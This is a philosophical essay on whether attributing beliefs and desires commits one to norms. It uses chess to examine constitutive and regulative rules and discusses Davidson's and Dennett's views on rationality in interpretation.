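# Constitutive and Regulative Rules, and What Attributing Beliefs, Desires and Values Commits One To

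## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Someone who says of a neighbour, "She believes the shop is open and wants milk", attributes a belief and a desire to her. People make such attributions mostly to explain or predict what somebody does, and this one suggests that the neighbour will go to the shop. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether the speaker has only described her, as he would by mentioning her height, or has also held her to a standard. By that standard, she has made a mistake if the shop is shut, and something is wrong if she wants milk, is sure the shop has it, and stays at home though nothing prevents her from going. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, defends a view of the second kind, on which everyday talk of beliefs and desires regulates people as well as describing them. The question arises for every subject to which people ascribe such states, including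 infants, dogs, companies and, lately, language models.

Many philosophers who think that someone attributing a belief does more than describe compare believing with playing chess. The comparison relies on the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules. A constitutive rule makes an activity possible. Without the rules of chess, for example, there would be no checkmate. A regulative rule governs behaviour that could exist without it, as table manners govern eating. If norms constitute belief and desire as the rules of chess constitute checkmate, then anyone who attributes a belief takes part in a normative practice, whether or not they realize it.

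Normativism is the view that states such as belief and desire, or their contents, are essentially subject to norms or determined by them. Wedgwood (2007), in *The normativity of the intentional*, notes that many philosophers have held this view, finds many of their arguments unsuccessful, and ends by sketching one that may succeed. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) still reports little consensus. This is partly because the term covers several claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting others.

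### Attitudes, norms and reasons

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, mental states in which someone takes a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which mean the same and so express the same proposition. The proposition is the content of the attitude, so the content of the neighbour's belief is that the shop is open. She could also hope or fear that the shop is open, and these would be different attitudes to the same content. Desires can be paraphrased to fit this pattern, since wanting milk is, on the usual reading, wanting it to be the case that one has milk. The attributor is the person who ascribes the attitude, here the speaker, and the subject is the person it is ascribed to, here the neighbour.

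A norm is a standard for what someone ought to, may or may not do, believe or want. Norms come from morality, prudence, law, etiquette and games, among other sources, and some are merely instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Georg Henrik von Wright: if you want a hut to be habitable, you ought to heat it. Someone content to leave the hut cold can ignore this norm. Normativists about belief need a norm that applies to a belief because it is a belief, whatever else the believer wants.

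The wording of a conditional norm affects what it requires. Suppose the neighbour wants milk and believes that only a trip to the shop will get it. On a narrow-scope version of the norm, anyone with that desire and that belief ought to go to the shop. On a wide-scope version, she ought to see to it that if she has both, she goes. She can comply by going, by ceasing to want milk, or by changing her mind about how to get it. If milk makes her ill, the narrow-scope norm still implies that she ought to go and buy some, which is hard to accept, whereas the wide-scope norm allows her to give up the desire instead.

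"Reason" also has more than one use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. It quotes T. M. Scanlon's phrase for a normative reason, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. If the neighbour walks to the shop after it has closed early, her motivating reason may be that, as she sees it, the shop is open, but no fact about its hours counts in favour of the walk. Valuing something is a stronger attitude than merely wanting it, and on many accounts it includes the thought that one has a normative reason.

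A norm has normative force when the fact that it requires something is itself a reason to do it. Many norms seem to lack this force. For example, a secret society's rules may require a particular handshake, but a member who no longer cares about the society may have no reason to give it. *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* draws a similar distinction between a norm's categorisation scheme and its force-maker. In this example, the scheme sorts handshakes into right and wrong ones, and the force-maker would be whatever makes that sorting binding on anyone.

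### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content, since the neighbour might both believe that the shop is open and want it to be open, so content alone does not distinguish them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions, which are true or false, and desires to commands, which people satisfy or fail to satisfy. Philosophers usually call the difference one of direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. The idea goes back to a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it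 by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record.

The neighbour's belief resembles the detective's record, and her desire resembles the shopping list. When she finds the shutters down, she will stop believing the shop is open, but she may well still want milk and try the next street. This contrast concerns either what she will do or what she ought to do, depending on how one reads the words "is to fit".

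Michael Smith's account of the difference between belief and desire is descriptive and makes no claim about what anybody ought to do. On this account, which Sobel and Copp quote, a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the subject has a perception with the content that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to last and to dispose the subject to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp object that the account either gets cases wrong or is circular. A driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but has no inclination to stop believing that the road is dry, because she takes the appearance for an illusion. One could add that the subject must take the perception to be accurate, or to be evidence, but then the account uses a belief to explain what a belief is. The account also has trouble with desires. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win until they begin to lose, and then the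 desire disappears, as only a belief should on Smith's account.

On a normative reading, one ought to change one's beliefs to fit the world, and the world ought, roughly, to change to fit one's desires. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory 2012) defends an account of this general kind. Sobel and Copp think the normative reading fares no better. It holds that a belief ought to match the facts, while a desire can be perfectly proper when the facts are otherwise. They object that this assumes the difference between being true and being satisfied, which direction of fit was introduced to explain. They agree that epistemic norms apply to belief and norms of practical reason to desire, but doubt whether those norms help to make a belief a belief.

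The normative reading also suits belief better than desire. If the shop is shut, the neighbour's belief is mistaken, while her desire goes unsatisfied without anyone necessarily having made a mistake. In Anscombe's story, the shopper's mistake was an action, putting the wrong thing in the basket, so the story supports a standard for belief better than one for desire. Direction of fit also cannot settle whether attributors only describe, because it introduces no norm on Smith's reading and assumes what is in dispute on the normative reading.

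### The comparison with chess

Castling is possible only in chess. If a child slides a toy king two squares along a shelf and puts a rook on its other side, the child has not castled, because there is no game. Perhaps believing also depends on rules. Suppose a brain state switches on when a shop opens and off when it closes. If believing is like castling, this state is not a belief until some system of norms applies to it, under which it can be correct or incorrect and can support or exclude other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a definition of constitutive rules broad enough to cover such a case: rules are constitutive of an activity if nobody can engage in it unless they are in force. This is broader than the formula associated with John Searle, who made the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules famous.

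The word "constitutive" can mislead because it describes both conditions and standards. A thing must meet a constitutive condition to belong to a kind. A constitutive standard applies to a thing because it belongs to a kind, but the thing can fail the standard and still belong. Having content is plausibly a constitutive condition of belief. Truth can be at most a constitutive standard, because the neighbour who is wrong about the shop still has a belief. Chess players also learn the rules of chess, can usually state them and are free to decline a game, whereas hardly anyone could say when they agreed to start believing.

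### Three claims and a further question

The remark that attributing attitudes means buying into a normative game can express at least three claims.

(1) Anyone who attributes beliefs and desires must endorse some norms of rationality, that is, standards for how a mind ought to work.

(2) The attitude is subject to norms, whatever anyone accepts.

(3) The subject must itself accept or follow norms in order to have the attitude.

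Whichever of these is true, we can still ask (4) whether the norms have normative force, so that their requiring something is a reason to do it.

Claim (1) is about the speaker. It comes up most naturally within interpretationism, the view that a system has the attitudes that best make sense of its behaviour on the assumption that it is largely rational. Claims (2) and (3) are about the neighbour, and they differ over what it takes for a norm to be in force for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possibilities. She may follow the rule, meaning that she tries to do what it says. She may accept it without trying to follow it every time, like an ice hockey player who accepted the rules by joining the game but deliberately spears an opponent and takes the penalty. Or the rule may be in force whatever her attitude to it, as the law is for citizens who reject it. Claim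 (3) is true only if she follows or accepts the norm, which claim (2) does not require. This difference affects who can have attitudes. An infant reaching for a bottle presumably accepts no rules about what to think or want, so claim (3), unlike claim (2), implies that she does not yet want the milk.

Normativists hold claim (2) in different forms. Some say that a state is a belief, or has the content it has, because certain norms apply to it. Others say only that if a state is a belief, certain norms apply to it, whatever made it a belief. A separate dispute is about whether the concept or the thing itself is normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* report Allan Gibbard's position that the concept of meaning is normative while the property of meaning is not. Similarly, one could hold that to think of a state as a belief is to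 think of it in normative terms, though the state itself is an ordinary fact about a brain. *The Unruly Mind* (Schnurr 2017), a thesis against normativism about belief, treats normativism about the state and normativism about the concept as separate targets, alongside two versions that start from the aims or functions of belief.

The neighbour's case shows that one can accept (2) and deny the rest. If her belief is subject to a norm of truth, it is incorrect when the shop is shut. A cynic who thinks truth overrated and has no opinion about how minds ought to work can still report that she believes the shop is open, and that she is mistaken by the standard for beliefs, just as a man who despises chess can report an illegal move. A defender of (1) may reply that the cynic relied on norms of rationality to work out what she believes. Perhaps he did, but showing this would take an argument about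 interpretation, which (2) does not supply. The neighbour may never have thought about what she should believe. Even if she neither accepts nor follows any rule on the matter, her belief is still incorrect when the shop is shut, so (2) does not entail (3). If she then finds a full bottle in the fridge and stays at home, her belief about the shop remains incorrect, but one can doubt that its incorrectness gives her any reason to check it or give it up. Anyone who has that doubt accepts (2) and answers no to (4).

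Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, gives a more general reason for keeping (4) separate. Some judgements, such as "She ought to buy milk", can be true only if somebody has an obligation, a permission or a reason. Others, such as "Her doctor says that she ought to buy milk" or "If she ought to buy milk, she will need money", contain the same normative concept but could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. These are normative only in their subject-matter. Laurier argues that attributions of attitudes might be normative in this way if, for example, nobody could fully explain the concept of belief without using the concept of what one ought to do. Showing that such attributions place nobody under an obligation would then not refute normativism, although nearly all the discussions he knows of have concentrated on that point.

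Paul Boghossian had set a stricter requirement, that an interesting normativism about meaning derive an "ought" from the attribution of meaning alone, without help from the person's desires. His reason was that any fact yields an "ought" given a suitable desire. If it is raining and you don't want to get wet, you should take your umbrella, but nobody concludes that rain is normative. Laurier thinks this example backfires when applied to attitudes, because no "ought" follows from premises that contain no normative concept. So if the umbrella inference is good and rain is not normative, the normative element must be in the other premise, that you want to stay dry, which itself attributes an attitude.

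The same reasoning runs into difficulty when both premises are attributions. From the premises that the neighbour believes the shop is open and that she wants milk, many people would conclude that she has some reason to go. If that inference is sound, at least one of the two attributions has a normative subject-matter, but the inference does not show which one, or that both do. Laurier also doubts that such inferences are strictly valid. He concludes that a normativist who argues this way needs at least one kind of attribution that yields an "ought" or a reason without relying on another attribution, and the obvious candidate is belief.

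## What chess shows about two kinds of rule

Philosophers who compare believing with playing chess mostly take their view of rules from two works, John Rawls's article "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) and John Searle's book *Speech Acts* (1969). Both distinguish rules an activity depends on from rules it could exist without. Critics have attacked the distinction since the 1970s, and chess does not fit it neatly. The details matter for belief because someone who says that belief is like chess might mean that a state must obey certain norms to be a belief, or only that certain norms apply to it.

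### Rawls and Searle

Rawls contrasted rules of thumb with rules that define a practice. People form a rule of thumb by noting which choice usually turned out best in past decisions, which would have been the same without the rule. The rules of a practice come before the actions they define. Rawls's example, which Hindriks repeats in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, is stealing a base in baseball. A child can run from one white bag to another in any park, but she steals a base only if the rules of baseball apply. Rawls drew the distinction to defend a form of utilitarianism. He held that the benefits of promising justify the practice, but don't entitle someone who has made a promise to reweigh them each time.

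The idea is older than Rawls. In their introduction to Argumenta's *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018), Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec trace it to the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski, who wrote in 1924 that nobody could make a rook's move or a pawn's move if chess had no rules.

One of Searle's examples of a regulative rule is the rule of etiquette that hosts should send invitations at least two weeks ahead. Hosts could do this even if the rule didn't exist. Constitutive rules govern behaviour too, but they also make that behaviour possible. If football had no rules, twenty-two men could go through the same movements as two football teams, but they would not be playing football.

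Searle thought the two kinds of rule usually take different forms. A regulative rule has the form "Do X" or "If Y, do X", whereas a constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Placani (2017), in *Constitutive and Regulative Rules*, applies the constitutive formula to castling. X is moving the king two squares towards a rook and then putting the rook on the square the king passed over, Y is castling, and C is a game of chess. The formula also applies to objects, such as notes issued by the Federal Reserve (X), which count as money (Y) in the United States (C). In his later work, Searle says they count as money because people collectively accept them as money.

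Searle also wrote that playing chess consists in acting in accordance with the rules, or at least with a large subset of them. Some later philosophers drop the qualification. In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero cites one who holds that a person is playing chess only if she moves her pawns as the rules allow.

### Defining a game and playing it well

Searle's contrast is easy to confuse with another, between rules that define a game and rules for playing it properly or well. Bernard Suits drew a contrast of this kind in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical study of games. In a passage that Reiland quotes in *Constitutive Rules*, Suits says someone who breaks a "rule of skill" usually plays badly to that extent, while someone who breaks a constitutive rule fails, at least in that respect, to play the game at all.

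Searle and Suits contrast constitutive rules with different things. Table manners govern eating, which needs no rules, whereas chess strategy governs a game that cannot exist without them. So "control the centre", the usual advice to occupy or attack the middle squares early on, is regulative only in the sense that people could play chess without it. García-Carpintero concludes that a rule is constitutive or regulative only relative to a particular practice. He originally used strategic advice for novices as his example of regulative rules. He changed the example, though unpersuaded, after a referee objected that regulative rules are edicts of the kind a ruling body issues.

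The same confusion can arise about belief. "Check surprising news with a second source" looks like advice for believing well, and people could have beliefs without ever hearing it. A normativist about belief needs a norm that is constitutive of belief, as the rule for moving bishops is constitutive of chess.

### Four rules

Bishops move only diagonally. This rule is constitutive of chess, since a bishop is whatever piece has that role in the game, and without such roles there would be no chess. It also governs how people push a piece of carved wood across a board, which they could do without the rule. And the rule is less essential to chess than it seems. Morin remarks in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules* that some people feel chess would not be chess without queens and bishops, even when they know that both were added to an older game. García-Carpintero replies to such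 worries by distinguishing two uses of a game's name. "Chess" can refer to a game with exactly the present rules, or to a historical series of games, each with its own rules. The present rule for bishops is essential to chess only in the first use.

In tournaments, players must press the clock with the hand that moved the piece. García-Carpintero classifies this rule as regulative, because people would still be playing the same game if a device stopped the clock for them, and because the rule does not apply online. But the rule is in the official laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, and he grants that it may be a borderline case. Whether a rule is constitutive therefore does not depend on whether it appears in the rule book.

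The aim of checkmate combines a definition of checkmate (roughly, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer), a rule that whoever gives checkmate wins, and the players' normal aim of winning. A story by Hubert Schwyzer, retold in Argumenta, suggests that chess needs the aim as well. In Schwyzer's Ruritania, a priest enacts chess once a year to discover the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish, and if black mates white, there will be trouble. The priest moves every piece as our rules require and there are checkmates, but nobody wins or loses. He is performing a rite, so following the rules of movement is not enough to make an activity the game of chess.

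"Control the centre" is a rule of thumb in Rawls's sense. It sums up what has worked in past games, and a player can ignore it for a whole game and still win. It also depends on wanting to win, much as the advice to heat a hut depends on wanting the hut to be habitable.

### Four people at a chessboard

Someone can break a rule of chess and still be playing chess. A beginner does this when she confuses her bishop with a rook and slides it along a row. When players or officials notice an illegal move, they normally go back to the last legal position and continue the game. Reiland describes a case from the 2017 World Blitz Championship, in which Magnus Carlsen put Ernesto Inarkiev in check and Inarkiev, instead of dealing with the check, gave an illegal check of his own. Carlsen, short of time, moved his king, and the final ruling was that the two should resume from the last legal position.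 The American rules that García-Carpintero cites go further. If each player has made ten more moves before anyone notices an illegal one, the illegal move stands as part of the game and play continues.

A player who cheats by moving his bishop from a light square to a dark one is still playing chess, even though he breaks the rule on purpose. García-Carpintero compares this to the case of Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher who is generally thought to have thrown illegal "spitballs", balls doctored to move unpredictably, throughout his career. If breaking the rule meant that he wasn't playing baseball, then Perry never pitched in the games where he threw spitballs, and his teammates didn't play in them either.

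The cheat is also a problem for the more careful suggestion that playing chess is trying to follow its rules, because he isn't trying to follow the rule about bishops. Reiland makes the same objection with a basketball player who fouls an opponent openly because it is good strategy at that point. The referee awards free throws, and both teams treat the foul as something that happened in the game.

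A father playing chess with his daughter tries to lose. He leaves his queen undefended and ignores all the advice about the centre, but he never makes an illegal move. Suits defined playing a game partly as trying to reach its goal, which in chess is checkmate, so by his definition the father is not playing. García-Carpintero thinks someone like the father can still be playing, because he can still be committed to the rules. If he slid a bishop along a row, his daughter could rightly object. García-Carpintero's view seems better, since the daughter does checkmate an opponent, even if a poor one. So an activity may need an aim to be chess, even though not every player has that aim in every game.

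The last person is a window dresser who arranges a chess set in a shop. She slides a bishop along a diagonal because it looks better nearer the lamp. The movement fits the rules of chess, but she isn't playing, so sliding the bishop along a row wouldn't have been an illegal move. She may not know chess, but that wouldn't fully explain why she isn't playing. Reiland describes a competent player who moves pieces on a large display board so that an audience can follow a game elsewhere. That player moves every piece correctly but is only representing a game.

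### Conditions and standards

The beginner is playing chess despite breaking the rule about bishops, while the window dresser moves her bishop as the rule requires but is not playing. Obeying the rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for playing. The two people differ because the rule applies only to the beginner. Someone is playing chess only if the rules of chess apply to her, which makes their applying a constitutive condition of playing. The requirement that she move her bishop diagonally is a constitutive standard, which she can fail to meet while still playing.

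García-Carpintero defends a similar distinction by asking how to define castling. A player may not castle while her king is in check. On a descriptive reading, a movement is castling only if the king is not in check, so a player who tries to castle out of check has not castled. On a normative reading, a movement is castling only if players are not allowed to make it while the king is in check, so the same player has castled illegally. García-Carpintero points out that the official laws use words such as "illegal" here, which favours the normative reading. Both readings define castling, but the normative one includes a norm in the definition.

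He takes this pattern from Timothy Williamson's account of assertion, according to which one must assert something only if one knows it. A liar who says that the shop is open breaks the rule and still makes an assertion. We criticise him for asserting something he didn't know, which would make no sense if breaking the rule meant he had asserted nothing.

Some violations seem to end a game, which might suggest that playing requires obeying certain rules. Ishani Maitra imagines Derek, a baseball player who has had his three strikes but refuses to leave the batter's box because he thinks spectators would enjoy a fourth. Maitra thinks he has stopped playing baseball. Reiland agrees, but explains this by Derek's public refusal to accept the three-strikes rule, which means the rule is no longer in force for him. Suits describes a "spoilsport" who denies that his king is immobilised while waving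 it in the air. García-Carpintero says spoilsports cannot behave as they do and also rationally intend to be answerable to the rules.

If either explanation is right, someone can break a rule of chess now and then and still be playing, but someone who ignores the rules altogether is not. Belief may work similarly. Like the beginner, the neighbour who wrongly believes that the shop is open has fallen short of a standard. A creature whose inner states never responded to evidence or to one another would be more like the window dresser, and we would have little reason to call those states beliefs.

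### Whether the distinction concerns rules

Searle's formula cannot by itself separate the two kinds of rule, because almost any rule can be written in either form. Morin rewrites "Drive on the right" as a rule that not driving on the right counts as an infraction, and the rule for knights as an instruction for moving them. Searle foresaw this difficulty and admitted that one could twist a dress code into the form "Non-wearing of ties at dinner counts as wrong officer behaviour". He replied that "wrong officer behaviour" appraises what somebody did, whereas a term like "checkmate" specifies it. Reiland finds this unhelpful, because "checkmate" is plausibly just a name for a situation the other rules already make possible.

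Ruben (1997), in *John Searle's The Construction of Social Reality*, objects that Searle has distinguished two kinds of description rather than two kinds of rule. If we describe the twenty-two men on the field as running after a ball, it does not follow that any rules exist, but if we describe the same movements as playing football, it does. A defender of Searle might use this difference to sort the rules, calling a rule constitutive if some description of an action entails that it exists and regulative if no description does. Ruben answers with an invented verb, "send*", which means to send something where there are rules about sending it, so "She sent* an invitation" entails that rules about sending invitations exist. Anybody could coin a verb like this for any rule, so no rule would be regulative, and it is only an accident of vocabulary that English has the word "castle" and lacks "send*".

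Morin agrees but thinks the point is trivial. "Doris is eating an apple" entails that there are apples, but nobody concludes that apples have a special power to constitute actions.

Ruben's argument succeeds against attempts to draw the distinction by entailment alone. But his verb differs from castling in a way that doesn't depend on entailment. People would still send invitations without the rule of etiquette, because they want guests at their parties, but hardly anyone would move a king two squares and put a rook on its other side without the rules of chess. People adopt the rule about invitations to improve something they already do, whereas they adopt the rules of chess so that there is a game to play.

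Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that every rule is both constitutive and regulative. Placani sets out his two examples. A man gives £50 to Mr Jones, a tax inspector, and thereby pays his income tax. Someone says "I promise" and thereby makes a promise. Each action has one description that would fit it even if there were no rule, and another that presupposes the rule. Since such a pair is available for every rule, Raz concludes that every rule regulates one thing and creates another. He accepts that only some acts need a rule to explain them fully, but denies that this corresponds to a difference between rules.

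Placani replies that the two kinds of rule differ in whether they give anyone a reason to act. A law requiring people to pay income tax gives them a reason to pay it, but the rule for castling gives players no reason to castle. They castle for their own reasons, such as keeping the king safe, and the rule only settles how to do it. Placani adds that nobody can violate the castling rule, because a player who tries to castle with the wrong pieces fails to castle rather than castling badly.

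This works for the part of the rule that specifies what castling is. It works less well for the part about check, which tells players when they may not castle. It fails for the rule about how bishops move, because the beginner who slid her bishop along a row did violate that rule. If nobody can violate a constitutive rule, then most of the rules that chess players learn are regulative, including those without which there would be no chess.

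Reiland and Morin conclude instead that constitutive rules are a special case of regulative ones. On Reiland's formulation, for example, one may move a pawn two squares forward only if it has not moved before. This rule is regulative relative to moving bits of wood, which people could do anyway, and constitutive relative to playing chess, which it makes possible together with the other rules. Searle also wrote that constitutive rules regulate, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Reiland thinks that statements beginning "such-and-such counts as checkmate" only define terms and are not rules. Placani reserves the name "constitutive rule" for almost exactly those statements, so part of the dispute is about what to call a rule.

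Hindriks keeps both the definitions and the norms by stating them separately. In his terms, a constitutive rule gives the conditions for having a status, and a status rule gives the powers, rights and duties that come with it. In the United States, for example, the constitutive rule is that notes issued by the Federal Reserve are money, and the status rule is that money is a means of exchange. One can treat the bishop in the same way, with a constitutive rule that a piece of a certain shape is a bishop and a status rule that a bishop may move only diagonally.

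Hindriks concedes to Ruben that the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules is linguistic. He imagines a simple society in which a piece of land is the property of whoever first occupied it, and whoever owns land has the exclusive use of it. Its members could replace both rules with a single regulative rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land has the exclusive use of it. The new rule doesn't mention "property", but it gives the same people the same rights over the same land. Hindriks infers that property exists in this society whether or not anyone has a word for it, and that the word only makes the arrangement easier to think about.

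Normativists about belief could borrow Hindriks's two-part structure by first saying what makes a state a belief, and then saying which norms apply to anyone who has one. But for Hindriks, a note is money only because people collectively accept that notes of its kind are money. A dog does not seem to need anyone's acceptance to believe there is food in the cupboard, so normativists have to find something else that connects the belief with the norms.

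### Putting rules in force

Reiland offers his own account of what distinguishes a player from someone who merely moves the pieces. On his account, playing a game means doing things one could do anyway, such as moving pieces, while putting the rules in force for oneself or accepting them as in force. He builds on a remark by William Alston about traffic regulations. A driver stopped for speeding cannot answer that she never chose to subject her driving to the speed limit. But people have some choice about when they are playing a game, and so about when its rules apply to them.

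For Reiland, accepting the rules means committing oneself to them, and in a game with other people the commitment has to be public. It need not include an intention to comply. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to repay it has still made a promise. Similarly, the cheat commits himself to the rules by sitting down to play, even if he plans to break them. The beginner also committed herself to the rules but broke one by mistake, while the window dresser made no commitment at all.

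Acceptance alone does not make a rule constitutive, since people also adopt private rules such as giving up sugar. Reiland adds two requirements. The rule, perhaps together with others, must state the necessary and sufficient conditions for an action to be permissible, and people must accept it because doing so makes a new action possible. He tests this on the rule that one may kiss a first date if and only if the two have arranged to meet again. The rule is merely regulative for someone who adopts it in the hope of a lasting relationship, but constitutive for someone who adopts it because kissing under it is a move in a game with her friends. On this view, a rule's wording does not determine which kind it is, so Reiland can answer Ruben without relying on what any description entails.

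The account suits games better than it suits belief. The neighbour who sees a light on in the shop believes that it is open without first choosing to let any rule apply to her, and she cannot suspend the rules of believing for an afternoon. Reiland considers a weaker form of acceptance for language, on which the rules of English are in force by default among English speakers and a speaker accepts them just by not opting out. Someone who is only testing a microphone can opt out of speaking English, but it is hard to say what opting out of belief would be. If norms apply to belief regardless of what the believer accepts, they resemble Alston's traffic regulations and are not constitutive rules in Reiland's sense. They could still be constitutive standards, because a standard can apply to a belief simply because it is a belief.

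### Whether a norm must be breakable

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue against normativism from a general point about norms, and Kevin Mulligan has suggested something similar. García-Carpintero discusses them in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*. If someone ought to do a thing, it must be possible for her not to do it. A norm forbids some combination of circumstances, and there is no point in forbidding what could never happen. Suppose that standing in a certain relation is part of what it is to have a belief with a certain content. Then nothing could be that belief and lack the relation, so there is nothing for a norm to forbid. Because the relation is constitutive, it is not a norm.

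A player who wrongly announces checkmate makes a false claim about the position but does not violate the definition of checkmate. Searle found it hard to see how anybody could violate the rule that defines checkmate, and he concluded that not all constitutive rules are normative.

A rule can be breakable in this sense even when players are physically unable to break it. A chess program may refuse every illegal move, but the rule about how bishops move is still a norm, which the program enforces. The definition of checkmate leaves nothing to enforce, because a position that doesn't meet it isn't checkmate.

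Glüer and Wikforss apply the argument to inference. Suppose that part of having the concept "if" is being disposed to conclude that the shop is shut when one believes both that it is Sunday and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut. Someone without this disposition would lack the concept, so she would not be reasoning wrongly with it. The normativist may reply that violations are possible, because people who have the concept sometimes fail to draw the conclusion when they are tired. Glüer and Wikforss accept that this happens but deny that it is a violation, because a person does not do something she ought not to do just by departing from her usual disposition.

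The argument works against constitutive conditions, but it does not show that constitutive standards are not norms. A rule counts as a norm only if someone can disobey it. Nobody can play chess unless the rule about bishops applies to her, but she can break that rule while playing. A norm can therefore be constitutive of an activity and still be breakable within it.

García-Carpintero grants the argument up to a point. He distinguishes two senses of "normative". Something is normative in the weak sense if its definition mentions what people must or may do, and in the strong sense if it gives somebody a reason to act. His example is a group of friends who play rummy and disagree about whether a player may lay down only one combination of cards in a turn or as many as she likes. These are two possible games with different rules. The friends are playing at most one of them, and the rules of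 the other give them no reason to do anything. Both games are normative in the weak sense, but a game that nobody plays is not normative in the strong sense.

Normativists about belief can therefore answer the breakability argument only with norms that a belief can violate. Truth is such a norm, if it is a norm of belief at all, because there are false beliefs. Consistency is a harder case. People often have beliefs that turn out to conflict, but it is doubtful whether the neighbour could believe, at the same time and with full attention, that the shop is open and that it is not. If she could not, then avoiding such blatant contradictions is a condition of having those beliefs, and a requirement to avoid them would not be a norm.

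## Whether the attributor must endorse norms of rationality

If the neighbour cannot believe, with full attention, both that the shop is open and that it is not, then anyone who attributes both beliefs to her has misunderstood her. To avoid this mistake, attributors only need to know that nobody can have such a pair of beliefs. According to claim (1), they must also endorse some norms of rationality. In the best-known argument for something like claim (1), Donald Davidson held that we can find out what people think only by assuming that they are largely rational. Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction. Their critics point out that we often attribute attitudes to people who reason badly, and that we can use a norm to predict someone without endorsing it.

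### Davidson's argument

The argument starts from the fact that people attribute attitudes in groups. Neither the belief that the shop is open nor the desire for milk would by itself explain the neighbour's walk. Similarly, Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that a belief would hardly be the belief that it is about to rain if it did not tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry take an umbrella.

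The next premise is that behaviour alone fits many combinations of attitudes. The neighbour might be walking to the shop because she thinks it is open and wants milk. Or she might think it is shut and want to read the opening hours on the door, or think it is a chapel and want to pray. If we may credit her with any desire we like, we can fit almost any belief to her walk. Watching her for longer is of limited help, because each new action also fits many combinations.

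Davidson's third premise is that only an assumption of rationality narrows these combinations down. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. An interpreter who follows it reads a person's beliefs as mostly true and consistent, and her actions as mostly reasonable given those beliefs, by the interpreter's own standards. If the neighbour can see the tills and the queue, charity counts against saying that she thinks the place is a chapel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes that, even with charity, several interpretations may fit everything a person does.

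These premises might show only that charity is our best method, in which case a thoroughly irrational creature could have beliefs we would never discover. Davidson rules this out with a further premise about what makes a belief the belief it is. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure she believes the second, we have probably misunderstood any remark that seems to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. His reason is that we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to other beliefs, not that people seldom contradict themselves. If we change enough of those relations, we are no longer talking about the same belief. He concludes that "what is too far out of line is not thought".

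On this view, being largely rational is a constitutive condition of having attitudes. Any particular principle of reasoning is at most a constitutive standard, because someone can occasionally break it and still have beliefs. Davidson adds that there is no definite list of basic principles and the background of rationality can take various forms. This makes the view more plausible but harder to test.

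Davidson's remarks about the attributor come closest to claim (1). He argues that anyone who ascribes thoughts to another person necessarily uses his own norms, because he cannot check whether she shares them without first assuming that she mostly does. Astronomers rely on norms too, for example when they choose the simpler of two theories, but an interpreter, unlike an astronomer, also has to find what he is studying rational.

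Davidson also describes an argument with someone who rejects his norms. She is choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small, because each time the difference in rent is slight. But she prefers the small to the large, because a difference of $400 is too much. When Davidson objects that decision theory forbids such preferences, she answers that those are his standards, and that if all three houses were available she would take the large one. Davidson decides that he should not have tried to make her admit that she ought to subscribe to decision theory, since everyone who has attitudes already subscribes to its principles.

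Davidson then admits that "subscribe" is misleading. Nobody can decide whether to accept the basic norms, because a creature that can decide anything already conforms to them most of the time. So on his view an attributor has these norms because he is a thinker, and would have them even if he never attributed a belief to anyone. If endorsing a norm means approving of it, having the norms in this way is less than claim (1) requires.

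### Dennett's procedure

Dennett usually illustrates his method with a chess computer, an example that Stich (2011) quotes at length in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. One could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, or from its program, the design stance. Most opponents can do neither, so they take the intentional stance. They work out what a good move would be, given the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it.

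To predict what a system will do, we first work out what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history. We then work out what it ought to want, given its biological needs and the practical ways of meeting them. Finally, we predict that it will do what would be rational for something with those beliefs and desires. Suppose a neighbour has run out of the milk she drinks every morning and has walked past a shop's lit window. She ought to believe that the shop is open and to want some milk, so we predict that she will go in. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in this way as an intentional system, whatever is going on inside it.

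Dennett's procedure uses "ought" in its first two steps and "rational", which he describes as a term of cognitive approval, in the third. This wording makes the procedure seem to require the endorsement that Davidson's argument did not, but the prediction about the neighbour would be just as good if we replaced "what she ought to believe" with "what people who walk past a lit shop window usually believe". Stich adds that we often have no idea what a creature ought to believe. Most of us cannot say whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there, but we can still predict that it will flick out its tongue.

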